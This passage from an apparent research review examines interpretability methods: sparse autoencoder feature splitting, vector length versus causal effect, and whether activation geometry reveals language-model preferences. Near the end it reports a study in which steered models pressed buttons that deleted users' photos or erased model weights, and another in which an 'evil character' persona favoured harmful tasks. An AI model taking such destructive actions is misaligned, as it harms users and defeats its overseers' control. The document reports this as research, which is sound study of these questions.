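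The penalty is lower for the nine combinations. If "blue" and "square" have arrows of length 1 at right angles, the penalty is 2λ when both latents fire, but 1.41λ when a single latent represents the combination. With the combinations, three latents involve "blue" instead of one, although the model hasn't learned anything new about blue. Each of the three also counts towards a shape, so it adds to the apparent importance of two concepts.

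Leask and colleagues inserted latents from one SAE into a smaller one to find out what larger dictionaries add. A latent should reduce the smaller SAE's error if it carries new information and increase it if it repeats what is already there. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary, and such latents tended to reduce the error. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The other 879 were similar to latents in the smaller dictionary and mostly split the same information into more specific pieces. So when a dictionary doubles in size, the number of latents for a concept can rise because the larger dictionary represents something the smaller one missed or because it divides up something the smaller one already had.

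Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in another GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta-SAE" expressed each direction as a sum of about four entries from its own dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

To check whether such breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts may not fully capture many of the latents.

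If the "Einstein" latent is partly about Germany, a researcher counting latents about Germany has to decide whether to include it. A small dictionary might have one latent for Germany and none for Einstein, while a large one might have dozens for German people, places and products. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

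### When splitting reflects the model

Some splits correspond to distinctions that the model uses. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the base64 latent for letters and the one for digits predicted mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent predicted another digit much less strongly. This is correct because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so one digit token rarely follows another.

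Another example is a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing. In the smallest dictionary, it raised the probability of general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem". The larger dictionary had separate latents for different fields. The machine learning latent made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and the abstract algebra latent did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

Any two different directions would affect the output somewhat differently, but these latents affect it in ways that suit the texts in which they fire. The SAE's training used no information about the model's output, so it couldn't have selected the latents for their effects. This is good evidence that the model itself distinguishes between the contexts.

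Latents are also fairly consistent between models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model with the same design but different random starting weights, and matched each latent from the first with the most similar one from the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. This makes it unlikely that most latents are artifacts of the SAE, though the result covers latents in general, not specifically those produced by splitting.

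Bricken and colleagues suggest that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. On this view, if a concept splits into many latents, the model makes many distinctions about it. The composite latents that Leask and colleagues found are evidence against this as a general account, but they don't rule it out for particular concepts such as base64. Researchers could test a particular latent by subtracting the simpler parts from its direction and checking whether the remainder affects the output.

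When the distinctions are real, the number of latents for a concept is some evidence of its importance in training. The model learned to treat machine learning and algebra differently because doing so improved its predictions, and a concept with many such distinctions probably contributed more to those predictions in total. But much of that contribution could come from how often people write about the concept. A latent also doesn't show what the model will do with the concept. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and to biological weapons, and they caution that representing lies is different from telling them.

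### Comparing two concepts fairly

To test whether a model gives higher priority to poisons than to rugby by counting the latents for each, researchers would have to use the same layer and the same dictionary, because the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty affect the count. The two concepts would also have to be equally common in the SAE's training text, which researchers can arrange by adding or removing passages, without retraining the model.

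Changing the text in this way would also help separate the SAE's contribution from the model's. If rugby had more latents only when the SAE was trained on more text about it, the extra latents would reflect the SAE's training data. If the difference persisted with equal amounts of text, it would have to come from the activations. The model's own training text might still contain more about rugby, so a fair test needs concepts that were about equally common there too. Their arrows should also be of similar length, since each latent used for a longer arrow reduces the SAE's reconstruction error more.

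The researchers would need a fixed rule for which latents to count. Chanin and colleagues add latents to a simple classifier one at a time and count another split only if the classifier's F1 score rises by more than 0.03. The researchers could apply the same rule to both concepts and check for cases that more specific latents have absorbed. Repeating the comparison with several dictionary sizes and training runs would show whether the result depends on one way of dividing up the activations. For a concept with known values, such as dates, Modell's method measures the curve directly, which avoids counting latents.

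Variety is the hardest thing to match. Poisons include thousands of substances, while rugby is a single sport, so poisons could have more latents because there is more to distinguish. The researchers would have to match the variety in the text, perhaps by comparing poisons with a subject that has a similar number of subtopics in an encyclopaedia. Matching the number of distinctions the model makes would remove the difference the test is meant to detect. If poisons still had more latents than the other subject, each with its own effect on the output, this would be reasonable evidence that training rewarded finer distinctions about poisons.

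## Vector length, variance and causal effect

PCA and ordinary sparse autoencoders favour features with long vectors, but these are not necessarily the important ones. Later layers can amplify a weak feature or make no use of a strong one. For example, GPT-2 represents days and months as circles but doesn't use these circles in calendar problems.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

In the "month" and "capitalised" example, stretching the activations and adjusting the weights that read them changed lengths and angles but not the output. The same adjustment can change a feature's share of the variance. Suppose a layer has two features at right angles, "question" and "French", each present in half of all texts. Both arrows have length 1, so each feature has a variance of 0.25, half of the total. If we double the activations along the "question" direction and halve the weights that read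 them, the variance of "question" rises to 1, which is 80% of the total. With a factor of ten, its share is 99%.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom extends in a network with two tables of weights and no ReLU. The network computes y = W₂W₁x, with activations h = W₁x in between. For any matrix Q that has an inverse, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel in the output, but the activations become Qh, which can stretch, squash or rotate them. The network can also store inputs that don't matter for the task, as long as the second table cancels them out. In one example, the researchers chose weights that arranged a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs for them.

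They similarly rearranged the activations of a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits. Its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted label. The exact outputs may have changed, but other edits to a ReLU network preserve them exactly. We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. We can also add a neuron with large activations that no later layer uses, which would add to the variance but have no causal importance.

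### What limits the freedom to rescale

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues don't have this freedom, because they use the same vector to write and read each feature. Doubling a vector doubles both the activation and the weight that reads it, so the reading becomes four times too large. Only rotations and reflections leave the output unchanged. If R is a rotation or reflection, then RᵀR is the identity, and (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. These changes preserve lengths and angles, so the geometry of these networks is much more meaningful than it would be with separate reading weights.

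Language models have separate weights in most places, but weight decay limits the choice between them. Braun, Grant and Saxe proved that in their linear networks, the solutions with the smallest total squared weights are identical except for rotations and reflections. To see why, suppose that the output has to change by 4 whenever a single feature's strength changes by 1, and that the network writes the feature with weight a and reads it with weight b, so ab = 4. The squares of 1 and 4 add up to 17, but the squares of 2 and 2 add up to only 8. In general, if the output has to change by s, the total is smallest when a = b = √s.

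In this idealised case, vector length does reflect causal importance. A feature that moves the output four times as far as another has a vector twice as long.

Training importance has a fainter effect. Suppose the network has to reproduce each feature at its original strength, so s = 1. Let I be the feature's importance, q the average square of its strength, and δ the amount of weight decay. With a = b, the loss is

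Iq(1 − a²)² + 2δa²,

which is lowest when a² = 1 − δ/(Iq). For δ = 0.001, a feature with Iq = 1 has a squared length of 0.999, and one with Iq = 0.01 has a squared length of 0.9. The arrow is only about 5% shorter although Iq is a hundred times smaller. If Iq falls below 0.001, the arrow disappears. Since q is proportional to how often the feature fires, length again depends on the product of importance and frequency.

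Braun, Grant and Saxe also found that resistance to noise in the weights favours the compact solutions, whereas accuracy on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. Large activations amplify errors in the weights that read them, and large reading weights amplify errors in the weights that produce those activations. In the digit network, versions with rescaled neurons lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. Networks that start with small weights also tend to end up with compact arrangements, without any explicit penalty.

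Normalisation also limits how freely features can be rescaled. A layer of a language model usually rescales its whole list of input activations to a standard length before using them. Doubling every activation then has no effect, but stretching one direction shrinks all the others. For example, two features at right angles with strengths 4 and 3 become 0.8 and 0.6. If we double the first, the strengths 8 and 3 become 0.94 and 0.35. Fixed weights in the next layer can't fully undo this, because the amount of shrinkage depends on what else is active. Normalisation therefore gives length some causal significance, since a long vector weakens the other features. Free rescaling may still be possible inside a layer, after normalisation.

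### Equal roles, unequal variance

These limits don't ensure that training gives equally useful features equal space. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes a direct test. The researchers trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each feature determined one output, and the trained networks got both right on all the test examples.

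*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. Both features are present half the time, and variance grows with the square of length, so the easy feature's vector is about 3.2 times as long. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters that correspond to the easy feature, but the hard feature isn't visible. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

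Part of the gap comes from the order in which the networks learned the features. They learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The rest comes from the way networks compute hard features. In a simpler case, a network has to report whether two inputs X and Y differ. It could use one neuron that fires for X without Y and another that fires for Y without X. The four possible inputs then produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with a total variance of 3/8. Whether X and Y differ explains only 1/8, a third of the total. The other two thirds reflects which of the two inputs is on. A network could also use one neuron for "at least one" and another for "both". The answer again explains a third of the variance,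 but the points form a different pattern. When the researchers counted the variance from every pattern of the hard feature's inputs, and also trained that feature first, the gap vanished and in some cases reversed slightly.

In another experiment, features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were again correct for all of them. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself. For arrows of equal length, variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the feature's frequency. This is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones, so the result doesn't prove that rare features had shorter arrows.

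To confirm that the networks used both features, the researchers took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then shifted the activations by multiples of it in either direction. This could flip the answer about either feature on every example without affecting the other, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. The two features had the same role, but comparing the effects of shifts of equal length would make the hard feature seem more important, and comparing variance would make the easy one seem more important.

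The researchers also trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, from scratch on small language-like tasks. Features that came earlier in a transformer's output tended to explain more variance in the layers near the output. With English sentences generated from a grammar, the identity of a noun explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because noun identity has many possible values and grammatical number has only two. Harder features sometimes explained more variance than easier ones. One type of image network learned colour first, but shape explained more variance. In simpler networks trained with a common optimiser and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, hard features eventually explained slightly more variance than easy ones. These influences might combine differently in a large language model trained on ordinary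 text.

Yao and colleagues recommended checking whether a geometric pattern is consistent across several training runs. This is a sensible test for arbitrary rescaling, but it may favour easy features. When Lampinen and colleagues compared the layouts of activations in separately trained networks, those trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one. Networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to one another, since each could compute it in a different way.

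They also consider whether "bias" is the right word, given that the features do differ and the differences have consequences. In the earlier experiments, for example, the researchers trained new classifiers on the activations of a finished network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Variance may therefore affect what a model learns next, even if its current outputs depend equally on both features.

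### Token vectors and their lengths

A language model's output layer is a good place to test the toy models' predictions, because it scores each possible next token with its own vector and researchers can count how often each token occurs. Liu and colleagues examined this layer in four families of models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a vector of non-zero length, even though there were many more tokens than dimensions. This matches their toy networks with strong superposition, which also stored every feature.

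As in the toy networks, the average squared cosine between token vectors again fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. For m = 768, this gives a typical cosine of 0.036, about two degrees from a right angle. But random directions have the same average, so the match isn't evidence that the models give important tokens more room. The researchers also rescaled every vector to length 1 first, so the comparison excludes differences in length.

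The lengths of output vectors are also hard to interpret because adding the same vector to every token's output vector changes the lengths but not the model's predictions. The probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores, and the addition shifts every score equally. For example, the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal lengths, but adding (3, 0) to both gives (4, 0) and (3, 1), with lengths of 4 and about 3.16. Subtracting the average output vector before measuring length removes this ambiguity.

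In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features had the longest vectors. Language models don't follow this rule consistently. In its discussion of GPT-2, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer output vectors. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that, after 10,000 training steps, the open model OLMo-1B had longer output vectors for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text. Above that, vector length fell with frequency.

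The same model stores its input token vectors in a separate table, and their lengths were still close to their initial values of 0.8 to 1.0, whatever the token's frequency. Lopardo and colleagues found that output vectors change much faster than input vectors early in training. If a model uses one table for both input and output, as many smaller models do, that table ends up resembling an output table. The length of a token's vector therefore depends on which table it comes from and how long training has lasted.

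*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of the numbers in its input vector. It also notes that normalisation gives these vectors equal length before the first layer processes them, so much of the difference has no immediate effect.

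A model can also record frequency in a vector's direction. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) shows that a token's average probability is closely related to its position along one direction that all output vectors share. Models learn this very early in training. That may partly explain why the frequency direction is prominent, since early learning gave a feature more variance in the small networks described above.

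### Length as information

The best explanation of length comes from word2vec. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, showed that the squared length of a word's vector reflects how much the word reveals about its neighbours. They measured this as

KL(w) = Σ p(v|w) log[p(v|w)/p(v)],

where p(v) is the overall frequency of word v and p(v|w) is its frequency near word w. If w has no effect on which words occur nearby, every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. Suppose there are only two possible neighbours, each with a frequency of 50% overall. A word that changes these frequencies to 90% and 10% has an information gain of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.37.

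In a text of 17 million words, "the" had an information gain of 0.04 and "Stenella", a genus of dolphins, had one of 10.24. For words that appeared more than 1,000 times, information gain explained 83% of the variation in squared length. A rare word's neighbours look more distinctive than they would in a longer text, because a word that appears only ten times can't have been near many others. Oyama and colleagues corrected for this and still found the relationship between information gain and length.

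Information gain measures a word's importance per occurrence, though some earlier studies took vector length to represent importance in general. The average information that words carry about their neighbours is Σ p(w)KL(w), so each word contributes its information gain multiplied by its frequency. If "the" makes up 6% of a text and "Stenella" is one word in a million, "the" contributes 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.0024 and "Stenella" contributes about 0.00001. "The" therefore contributes over 200 times as much, despite its much shorter vector. To get a word's importance in training from its vector length, we would have to multiply the squared length by the word's frequency.

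The theory also applies to a language model's final activations. Once the vectors are adjusted for their average and spread, their squared length reflects how far the model's prediction departs from overall word frequencies. A long vector here would therefore indicate a specific prediction, such as a name that is almost certain to come next, whether or not the prediction matters.

### Measuring the effect on the output

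Neither length nor variance reliably indicates a feature's causal importance, so researchers have to measure that importance directly. The usual method is to delete a feature and compare the model's predictions before and after. The formula for information gain works here too, with the original probabilities in place of p(v|w) and the new ones in place of p(v). If deleting a feature changes the probabilities of two possible next words from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the result is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25 ≈ 0.23. This number, called the KL divergence, is 0 only if the predictions don't change.

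Researchers can also measure the change in the loss, but this can miss changes in the model's behaviour. A deletion might make some predictions better and others worse, leaving the average loss the same. The measured effect also depends on the value that replaces the feature. If a feature is nearly always active at a strength of about 10, setting it to zero creates an unusual state that may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the feature's function. Replacing it with its average, or with its value from another text, avoids some of this disruption.

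Deleting features one at a time is slow, so researchers often use gradients, which show how fast the output changes when a feature's strength changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's strength gives an estimate of the effect of deleting it. This estimate can be badly wrong when the output has levelled off. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), where x is the strength of a feature. At x = 1 the probability is 99.995%, and the gradient is so small that the estimated effect of deletion is 0.05 percentage points. Deleting the feature lowers the probability to 50%, a drop about a thousand times larger than the estimate.

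The gradient alone also depends on scale. If a feature has a strength of 3 and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 2, it contributes 6 and has a gradient of 2. Doubling the strength and halving the weight reduces the gradient to 1, although the contribution is still 6. Multiplying the gradient by the strength gives 6 in both cases. Deleting the feature also has the same effect in both, but a push of fixed length has half the effect in the second. This is why equal pushes gave a misleading ranking of the easy and hard features.

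In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took the first 30 principal components of the activations before layer 10 of GPT-2 small and replaced each with its value from another text. The first component, which has the most variance, had the smallest effect on the output of all 30, with a KL divergence of only 0.01. Most of its variance comes from extreme activations at the first token of a text and smaller ones at the markers between documents. The researchers did not edit the first token, so the component may still matter there, but at the other positions its exact value hardly affects the output.

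Deletion can also underestimate a feature's importance if the model has another route to the same answer. For example, if the output is the larger of two features and both have a strength of 1, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the output to 0. Llama probably has a second route for month problems, since it still solved some of them without the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues switched off. Deleting features in pairs helps, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and a model may have more than two routes.

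Lampinen and colleagues warn that steering strongly along one feature can overwhelm the others, leading researchers to mistake one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour for the only one. They also point out that researchers usually intervene on features that PCA, clustering or a similar method has already found. Interventions can therefore show that a prominent feature has no effect, but they can't reveal an influential feature that nobody tested.

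### Autoencoders trained on the output

One way to reduce this problem is to include the model's output in the search for features. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, the output depends equally on both, but missing the easy feature would add about ten times as much squared error to an ordinary SAE as missing the hard one.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues instead trained SAEs by replacing the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and running the remaining layers. The loss was the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, plus the usual sparsity penalty. The model's own weights stayed fixed. A variant also penalised changes to the activations in later layers. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

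| What the SAE learns to preserve | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many latents per token as the others, and more in total. Some of its extra latents describe patterns that barely affect the output. At layer 10, one group of latents pointed away from the first principal component, which had very little effect. The group contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the variant.

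Feature splitting also seems to be less common. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "written by the author", while the variant's latents fired on "by" in a broad range of contexts. Latents in the ordinary SAE were also closer in direction to their nearest neighbours than those in the variant. The model may still distinguish between these uses of "by", but the finer distinctions apparently contributed little to its predictions at that layer. If a concept still has many latents under output training, that count is better evidence of causal importance than a count from an ordinary SAE. The count still depends on training settings, since higher learning rates left fewer latents in use.

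An SAE trained only on the output learned quite different latents when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting weights. Its reconstructions also changed the activations in later layers, so it may have reached the same predictions through different computations from those the model normally uses. The variant largely fixed both problems. Its latents were similar from one run to the next, and its later-layer activations were almost as accurate as those of the ordinary SAE.

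Both methods took between 2 and 3.5 times as long to train. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes a faster method, which trains an ordinary SAE first and adds the KL divergence to its loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run, but it improved performance slightly more than training on the output from the start. Such a short adjustment may be enough because an ordinary SAE has already found most of the directions that the output depends on, though it reconstructs some of them too weakly.

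Output training reduces the advantage of long vectors but not of common features, because the loss is still an average over text. A second latent for punctuation that lowers the loss by 0.001 on one word in twenty reduces the average by 0.00005. A latent for the danger feature for household cleaners reduces it by at most 0.000002. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, training would therefore favor the punctuation latent, which reduces the average loss at least 25 times as much.

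## Whether geometry shows what a model prefers

In everyday speech, someone's priorities are what they would choose, protect or refuse to give up. A model can represent something in great detail without giving it priority in this sense. To refuse to help with fraud, for example, a model has to recognise fake invoices and romance scams even when the request doesn't use the word "fraud". Training may therefore produce many separate directions for fraud in a model that refuses nearly every request to help with it. As with the danger feature for household cleaners, a model that preferred to help with fraud would need much the same distinctions.

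### Fitting utilities to choices

Researchers usually study what a model prefers by asking it to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

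They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. Utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

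Mazeika and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict each outcome's utility from the activations that outcome produced in the model. In larger models, the readout predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the activations contain enough information to rank the outcomes. But the researchers needed the model's choices to find the right direction among thousands of dimensions, and a readout can't show whether the model uses that direction when it chooses.

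Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this with an intervention. They had two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. A readout trained on 4,000 tasks predicted the utilities of 1,000 others with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. It was still fairly accurate on topics left out of its training, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87.

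The researchers added the readout's direction to Gemma's layer 23 activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the edit, the probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the readout was more accurate there. Gemma also had several perpendicular directions that each predicted its preferences, so it has no single "preference direction".

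### One set of weights, two sets of preferences

A readout like this might only detect types of task that the model tends to like. To check, Gilg and colleagues compared its scores for 500 harmful tasks and for harmless tasks on the same topics, first with Gemma as its usual assistant and then with Gemma told to play an evil character. On average, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones with the usual assistant, but 1.15 points higher with the evil character. A similar readout trained on a separate text-encoding model scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases, so the change in Gemma seems to reflect its preferences in that role, not just the wording of the conversation.

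Gemma had the same weights whether it played the assistant or the evil character, so any feature direction that can be read from the weights was also the same. But the utilities of the two roles had a correlation of −0.15. Someone who mapped only the weights would have to attribute the same preferences to both roles, and would be wrong about at least one. The difference appears only in the activations, and the researchers could interpret it because they had already fitted a direction to choices.

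### Emotions arranged by pleasantness

Directions can also come from text rather than from choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

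PCA arranged the resulting vectors roughly by pleasantness and intensity. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and the second correlated with intensity at 0.66. The researchers didn't find this surprising and expected that a simple text-embedding model might produce something similar. The arrangement shows that Claude has learned how emotions relate to one another, which it would need to know to write about a character who enjoys cruelty.

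To connect the vectors to preferences, the researchers paired each of 64 activities with every other and had Claude choose between them. They ranked the activities by Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

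This comes close to predicting preferences from representations, because the vectors were built without using any choices. But the researchers compared all the emotion vectors with Claude's choices before picking these two. The comparison also measured how strongly each activity activated a vector, not how the vectors were arranged. Many of the choices are also easy to guess from the wording, since most people would expect an assistant to prefer being trusted to committing fraud.

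Steering gave stronger evidence that the vectors affect choices. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the more positively a vector had originally correlated with preference, the more steering with it tended to raise scores (a correlation of 0.85).

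A direction that represents something unpleasant doesn't necessarily make a model avoid things. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, anger and other states. Steered and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models pressed a destructive button in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. Some buttons deleted a user's photos, and others erased the weights of another model or of the model itself. The models pressed them even when this offered no relief. Pain makes animals try to escape, but Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that this direction disrupts the avoidance of harm more than it prompts escape. Nobody could have inferred this from the direction's position among other directions.

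It can also be hard to tell whether a model prefers something or merely agrees with a statement about it. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dominant axis that combines what a model treats as good with what it treats as true. The readout that Gilg and colleagues trained on task choices also separated true statements from false ones. A high score for "smoking causes cancer" might therefore mean that the model accepts the statement rather than that it favours the outcome.

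### Values on a circle

Researchers have also looked for the geometry of human values. In psychology, Schwartz's theory of basic human values places them on a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. If 20 values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the cosine between two values k steps apart is cos(18°k). This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

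In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) compared this prediction with directions in language models. They obtained most of the directions by contrasting answers that express a value with neutral ones. In the base version of Qwen 3.5 9B, trained only to predict text, the best method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 with the circle. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a roughly similar arrangement for ten values, with 72.5% of the variance in the first two principal components.

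Even a perfect circle wouldn't show which value a model puts first. Each value would have the same set of cosines with the other 19, so rotating the circle by one step would move every value into its neighbour's place without changing the geometry. A model that puts power first and one that puts benevolence first could therefore have identical circles. Abootorabi and colleagues also rescaled every vector to length 1, which removed any differences in length that might have indicated a ranking.

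Some of the other directions came from training a vector directly to change the model's answers. These steered the model about as well, but their correlations with the circle were at most 0.12. A direction can therefore control how a model expresses a value without having the expected relation to other values. Interventions were needed to show that the arrangement did matter for side effects. When the directions matched the circle better, steering towards one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones.

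### What later training changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant with further training, called post-training, which makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise have fulfilled. If geometry reflected preferences, post-training should therefore change the geometry.

The best evidence about characters is in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). They had three models answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and trickster, and applied PCA to the average activations for each role. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was only 3% of the component's range from the evaluator and consultant end, but nearer the middle of the other components. The same analysis of 240 character traits put calm and conscientious at one end and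 flippant and bitter at the other.

The components were nearly identical in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the only model for which the researchers could make this comparison. They conclude that the model probably inherited these axes from pretraining, the initial training on text prediction. But the base model was processing answers written by the post-trained model, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, change less as it continues, and can still steer the model after post-training.

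The assistant's position among the roles is more informative than the shape of the space, because it shows which characters the model resembles by default. But this position summarizes how the model already answers, so Lu and colleagues had to steer the model along the axis to show that the axis affects behaviour. Pushing the model away from the assistant end made it more willing to abandon its identity as an AI and fully adopt another role.

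Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude's preferences. The base and post-trained versions ranked the 64 activities in much the same way, except that the post-trained version liked misaligned and unsafe activities less. They used the same emotion vectors for both versions, so they couldn't have detected a change in the vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues did measure such a change in Qwen, where the best correlation with the circle of values fell from 0.51 in the base version to 0.33 in the post-trained version. Post-training therefore alters some of the geometry, but the weaker correlation doesn't show which values the model now favours.

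### How stable the choices are

All this work assumes that a model's choices reveal preferences, but a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked to state their preferences. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' choices change sensibly when an outcome gets better. They took 100 outcomes from the set that Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a cure for a disease might reach more patients at each step. A coherent model should choose a better version over an alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences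 passed this test, although the models almost always picked the better version when they compared two directly. Larger models weren't consistently better. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time, and reasoning raised all three scores.

The test is strict, since a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. In 77% of the sequences, the choices still showed a statistically significant trend. The models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, but assigning each outcome a single utility may be too simple a way to describe their choices.

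One possible reason for cyclic choices is that a model has several sets of preferences. Suppose that it follows one of three rankings at random, each a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The overall choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether mixtures of rankings could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models chose inconsistently even when the wording and order stayed the same, and random noise around one ranking couldn't explain this. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. On moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, but nearly four were needed for GPT-OSS 20B. This matters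 for the search for preference directions because a model that follows two opposite rankings equally often looks indifferent on average, and a readout trained on that average would detect no preference.

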